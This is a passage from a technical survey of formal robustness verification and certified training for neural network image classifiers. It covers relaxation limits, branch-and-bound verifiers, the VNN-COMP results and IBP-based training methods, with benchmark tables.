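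Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLUs still in place, has the same optimum as the dual of the convex relaxation. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had used the first dual, and there had been some hope that it would be tighter. The optima are equal because the dual adds a linear penalty for any mismatch between a neuron's input and output, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it.

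They then computed this optimum on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The integer program ran for at most an hour per image, and a range in the table means that it left some images undecided.

| Training and test ε | Error under PGD | Worst-case error from integer programming | Certified error, best linear relaxation | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
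|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD examples, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear bound, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the PGD-trained network, the extra computation lowered the certified error by about ten points but left it at least 27 points above the true error. It could improve little on the network trained for the linear bound at ε = 0.1, because the faster bound was already within four points of the true error. Better slopes, as in α-CROWN, can approach the best linear relaxation but cannot be tighter than it.

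The barrier limits what one can prove about a given network but, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge, does not limit training in the same way. Training can produce networks on which even interval bounds, which are usually very loose, are accurate.

### Constraints that link neurons

The theorem covers only relaxations that treat activations one at a time, so a method that treats several together can avoid its limit. The second semidefinite relaxation does this, and later work has tried to reduce the computation such constraints require.

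*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds semidefinite constraints to CROWN's backward pass for L_2 balls. Ordinary linear bounds are especially loose for these balls because they limit each coordinate separately. This amounts to enclosing the ball in a box whose corners, in n dimensions, are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues proved that their bound can be tighter by up to a factor of √n for a network with one neuron and a ball centred on zero. They ran the method on networks with over two million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which are far too large for a semidefinite solver.

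Because one valid proof is enough, a verifier can also save time by trying the linear program first and running the semidefinite program only on images still uncertified. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on two 500-neuron MNIST networks, one trained on the gradient bound and one on the linear bound. At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite program alone certified 88% of images on each network, at 329 minutes per image. The cascade certified the same 88% in 42% less time on the first network and 82% less on the second. Adding the semidefinite constraints in stages, and skipping stages that hardly changed the bound, raised the savings to 66% and 89.5%. In a harder test, the cascade certified 36% of images against 22% for the semidefinite program alone, because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some images.

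Savings of nearly 90% depend on a network that suits the faster verifier. The 42% and 82% are the shares of images that the linear program certified, because the timings exclude the linear program. The 42% is hard to reconcile with the 2018 tests, where the linear bound certified at most 3% of images on a network trained on the gradient bound. At that rate, trying the linear program first would save almost no time.

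It is also possible to link a neuron's inputs without leaving linear programming. The triangle relates a neuron's output to the single number a that enters it. Ross Anderson and colleagues instead relate the output directly to all the inputs that make up a. For the second neuron of the example network, this yields the inequality

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le x_1-0.25\,x_2+0.75.$$

The extra inequality holds at the four corners of the ball and, because the ReLU is convex, everywhere between them. Since ReLU(a₁) is at least x₁ + x₂, the margin is at least 1.25x₂ + 1.55, which is never below 0.3. This one inequality closes the entire gap, but a neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, and a verifier has to find the few that help.

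### Splitting the unstable neurons

The remaining way past the barrier is branch and bound, which returns to splitting neurons into on and off cases, but only where a quickly computed bound fails. The verifier bounds the margin over the whole ball and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits one unstable neuron, bounds both cases, and continues only with cases whose bound is still negative.

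On the example network, a single split is enough. If the second neuron is on, its output is exactly a₂, and CROWN's lower line for the first neuron gives m ≥ a₁ − a₂ + 2.3 = 2x₂ + 2.3, which is at least 0.3. If the second neuron is off, the margin is at least 2.3. The split therefore raises CROWN's bound from −0.45, which failed to certify the example, to 0.3, the exact minimum margin.

Splitting the first neuron works less well, and shows what β-CROWN adds. Suppose that neuron is off, so a₁ ≤ 0. The upper line for the second neuron gives

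$$m\ge 1.3625-0.625\,x_1+0.625\,x_2,$$

which falls to −0.2 at the corner (1.5, −1). But a₁ is 0.5 at that corner, so the corner does not belong to this case. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, brings the condition a₁ ≤ 0 into the bound by adding βa₁ to the right-hand side, with β at least zero. The added term is never positive in this case, so the bound remains valid. With β = 0.625 the terms in x₁ cancel and the minimum rises to 0.1125. Like the slopes in α-CROWN, β is a free number that a GPU can tune by gradient ascent, so the verifier no longer needs a linear-programming solver to enforce its splits.

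The program α,β-CROWN combines both kinds of tuning with branch and bound. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out points the relaxation allows but the network cannot reach. On small networks, it also uses integer programming.

### What verifiers could settle by 2026

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives every program the same problems on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and 13 programs took part a year later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems and scoring 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in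 the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second with 2,278.6 points.

An entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, fairly close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

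Some of the "proofs" in such competitions are wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed program, and one from α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the reliability of a claim that none exists depends on the verifier's code and how it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

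The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN must have solved at least one of them, given its total score. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because changing one pixel makes far fewer neurons unstable than changing the whole image. The competition's vision transformers, which use the architecture behind modern language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team had cut them to two or three layers and tested them at a radius of 1/255.

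Even on networks trained to be easy to certify, the best verifier can fail to reach an answer. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. Two of the networks, tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, differ only in width. The narrow one has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and the wide one 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of images for the narrow network and 14.33% for the wide one. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would have the higher robust accuracy, 74.61% to 72.62%.

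## Interval bound propagation and certified training, 2018 to 2026

Branch and bound takes too long per image to use in certified training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires less computation than any other bound in use. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and discards everything else about how the neuron depends on the input. IBP proves very little about ordinary networks, but most of the best certifiable networks since 2018 were trained using it.

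### Pushing a box through the network

Gowal and colleagues describe the box of possible values at a layer by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so the limits after the activation are its values at μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

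Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's, because bounding the two scores separately can give a looser bound. Suppose the correct class scores 2z and a rival scores z, where z is the output of one neuron and lies between 0 and 2.5. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 0 − 2.5 = −2.5, while subtracting the weights first gives a margin of z, which is never below 0. They found that merging the two steps brought a small but consistent improvement.

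The two-neuron network is already in that form. Its ball has centre (0.5, 0) and radius 1, so each neuron's input has centre 0.5 and radius 2, which gives the limits −1.5 and 2.5 as before. Both outputs then lie between 0 and 2.5, and the worst margin is 0 − 2.5 + 2.3 = −0.2, so IBP fails to certify the input. The second neuron outputs 2.5 only at the corner (1.5, −1), where the first outputs 0.5 and the true margin is 0.3. IBP does not account for the neurons' shared inputs, so it combines two outputs that never occur together. CROWN's bound of −0.45 is even looser on this network, although CROWN is usually much tighter.

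Linear relaxations lose precision only at unstable neurons, but IBP also loses it between linear layers. If both neurons in the example were always on, the margin would be 2x₂ + 2.3 and could move by 2 in either direction, but the IBP bounds would allow a movement of 4. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂ with no activation between them, the true radius is |W₂W₁|ε and IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. These are equal only if positive and negative paths from a pixel to an output never cancel. Yuhao Mao and colleagues showed that IBP training tightens bound propagation and that other kinds of training do not, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. A network that has to avoid cancellation can represent fewer functions, which is one reason to expect a loss of clean accuracy.

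### How training made a loose bound tight

Matthew Mirman and colleagues had already trained networks on interval bounds, but training was unstable. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss to

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(f(x_0),y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat f_\varepsilon(x_0),y),$$

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and f̂ sets the correct class to its lower limit and every other class to its upper limit. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then lowers κ to a half and slowly raises ε. Their tests showed that raising ε gradually was necessary. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing also helped, and the best network for ε = 0.3 on MNIST had trained at 0.4.

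The table gives the error rates of their networks. The integer program was limited to ten minutes per image. The last column shows the earlier certified error they compared their results with.

| Data set and ε | Clean | PGD | Certified, IBP alone | Certified, integer program | Earlier certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
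| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

At the larger radii, IBP alone certifies almost everything the integer program can. The networks had adapted to the bound.

Speed accounts for part of this success. On the small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 8.5 seconds with PGD examples and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore tune IBP heavily and use it to train a network with 230,000 hidden units. They could not scale Wong's method to that size. Some of the ten-point gain at 8/255 may come from network size and tuning rather than from the bound itself.

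Wong and colleagues did better than IBP only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP's bound was also furthest from the integer program's. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, IBP produced the first network with a certified error better than guessing at ε = 1/255, 93.87% against 99.9% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. The network's clean error was 84.04%, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design had 48.84%. IBP also raised clean error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, to about three times the 16.66% of ordinary training.

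### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with each of five bounds. They measured each bound's tightness by using it to certify an ordinary network at many radii and taking the area under the resulting curve.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
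|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP limits on hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox bound treats unstable neurons as IBP does but handles linear layers exactly, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best one for IBP. Since training on hBox gave a worse network, gradient descent must have failed to find better ones that exist.

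Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, the first of which is that it can jump. Take a single neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For w just below zero, CROWN uses the flat lower line and the bound is 1. For w just above zero, it uses the sloping line and the bound is w, which is close to 0. At w = 0.1 the gradient points towards larger w, even though a small step the other way would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1. IBP's bound has no such jump, and neither does Wong and Kolter's.

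The other property is sensitivity, or how the bound responds to changes in the weights. If the first layer's weights move by δ, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in δ. With CROWN or Wong and Kolter's method, the bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

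The evidence that jumps in the bound harm training is fairly direct. Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened IBP in several ways that gave about equally tight bounds but different numbers of jumps. At one level of looseness, certified accuracy was 78.3% with the fewest jumps and 11.3%, about chance, with the most. The evidence that sensitivity harms training is more circumstantial. Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous but highly sensitive, and it still trains badly.

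Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) put the explanation to a test in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and makes local optima shallower. If jumps and sensitivity were the whole problem, CROWN should then train better networks than IBP. They certified every network with the same complete verifier and obtained these certified accuracies on a small convolutional network:

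| Data set and ε | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, but partly because smoothing made IBP worse. This version of the method replaces gradients with a crude estimate of the best direction from 256 random trials. At the two larger radii, ordinary IBP is still the best of the four. The explanation therefore fits the results at small radii but is incomplete at large ones, where Balauca and colleagues suspect that networks need IBP's stronger regularisation.

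The paradox also has exceptions. On a five-layer network at 2/255, CROWN reached 53.16% certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, against 45.36% for IBP, which fits the exception Gowal and colleagues found. A form of smoothing that needs less computation, averaging the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights, raised CROWN to 54.91%. On a wider version of the network it reached 59.34%, three percentage points more than the best IBP-based method trained on that network in the same study. But CROWN still takes too much computation for the seven-layer network usually used to compare methods, and IBP-based training does better on that network than smoothed CROWN does on the smaller ones.

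### What interval bounds cannot prove

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two limits on IBP that would hold even with a perfect optimiser. For one of them, they place points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, so a classifier can in principle be robust at any radius α below 1. IBP cannot certify all the points at radius α for any ReLU network with one hidden layer once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine for α = 0.5. Some networks with one hidden layer are robust on such data, so the failure comes from the IBP bound.

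Their more general theorem needs only three points. It shows that no ReLU network, whatever its depth or design, allows IBP to certify every interval inside each class's region, right up to the border where two regions meet.

This does not contradict an earlier theorem by Maximilian Baader and colleagues that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a network whose IBP bounds are nearly exact. Their theorem allows a small error, and at any fixed α below 1, a deep enough network can leave room for that error. Only proofs that reach the border itself are impossible.

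Mirman and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on images, because image benchmarks use a fixed radius and deep networks. Their theorems show that IBP makes some networks unusable, but not how much this lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Mixing intervals with attacks

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses IBP for the limits on hidden neurons and a single CROWN backward pass for the margin, so computation grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. Training gradually shifts from this bound to plain IBP. On the two-neuron network, CROWN-IBP gives the same −0.45 as CROWN, because the interval limits on a first layer are already exact. A year later, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced a weight initialisation that keeps interval bounds from exploding early in training,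 which shortened the long period of raising ε.

The next improvement came from giving up soundness during training. SABR, by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues (2023), runs PGD to find a harmful point in the ball, then applies IBP to a much smaller box around that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. In the two-neuron network, PGD finds the point (1, −1). A box of radius 0.2 centred at (1, −0.8) contains this point, and IBP gives a worst margin of 0.1 over the box. The true worst margin is 0.3 in both the box and the whole ball, so using the small box reduces IBP's error from 0.5 to 0.2. The 0.1 does not certify the whole ball, because most of the ball lies outside the box, so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

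MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, computes both extremes and mixes them:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Here α = 0 is training on PGD examples and α = 1 is pure IBP training. A related loss, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. With α = 0.1 on the two-neuron network, it would use a margin of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.25. The weight on IBP in such mixtures is often small. The best value is a compromise because, as α falls, clean accuracy rises, but certified accuracy rises only up to a point and then suddenly collapses.

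These networks are more accurate but harder to verify. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, incomplete verification, which takes little compute, certified the published MTL-IBP network on 51.35% of images, and complete verification certified it on 63.24%. At 8/255 the two figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. Much of the advance at small radii therefore depends on branch and bound becoming fast enough to verify networks on which IBP's own bound is loose.

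### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Networks trained only on PGD examples have higher clean accuracy and resist attacks better than certifiably trained networks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable student with the same architecture.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student network to match a teacher's values at the input to the last layer. Its method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the teacher's values on the clean image and the student's values over the ball. It approximates this distance with the same mixture of attack and interval bounds. Over six repetitions at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51%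 to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point and certified accuracy hardly changed. On 64×64 ImageNet, CC-Dist reached 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, compared with 15.96% and 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' network.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, works on the final class probabilities instead. It replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP with a measure of how much the student's probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean one, and keeps the IBP term unchanged. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which Melis and colleagues think makes the loss smoother.

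In a comparison with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, against 59.80% for CC-Dist. Most of that lead probably comes from the set-up. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified over 64% in De Palma's own experiments.

### Tuning every method again

Results like these are hard to compare because each method trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and researchers usually publish one point on that trade-off. Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev implemented the methods in one library, CTBench, and tuned each by grid search, but mainly for certified accuracy.

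Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared training methods by their full trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. They ran 300 tuning trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100, using a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose each new combination of settings, including learning rate, schedules, training radius and attack strength. They scored the trials with fast verifiers, then verified the best networks with α,β-CROWN. For each method, they kept the networks that no other network beat on both accuracies.

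A new hyperparameter search showed that earlier papers had tuned the older methods poorly. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy from the 67.60% reported in CTBench to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. One cause of the lower results was that researchers had stopped shifting gradually from clean to worst-case loss, as Gowal and colleagues had done, because they thought it unnecessary.

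The table lists their results beside those of the distillation papers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. For the first four methods, Kaulen and colleagues list two networks, and each cell shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18%, 55.99% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
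| CROWN-IBP | 76.33%, 60.94% | 52.47%, 34.41% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15%, 64.44% | 54.93%, 34.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

At small radii, the newer methods are clearly better than IBP, but their ranking is uncertain. Results varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point, so AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 could be due to chance. On TinyImageNet, a well-tuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both clean and certified accuracy without using a teacher. SABR generally did best when clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was.

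At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 32.04% in 2018 to 35.84%. All four methods that Kaulen and colleagues tuned, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the best overall trade-off. Better verifiers would hardly help, because the AD-CERT network's accuracy is only 36.69% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Its teacher had 41.99% accuracy under the same attacks, and its clean accuracy was 73.55%, 20 points higher than the student's. SortNet, which replaces ReLU layers with a design whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at this radius with 54.84% clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

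Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose settings by their score on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop.
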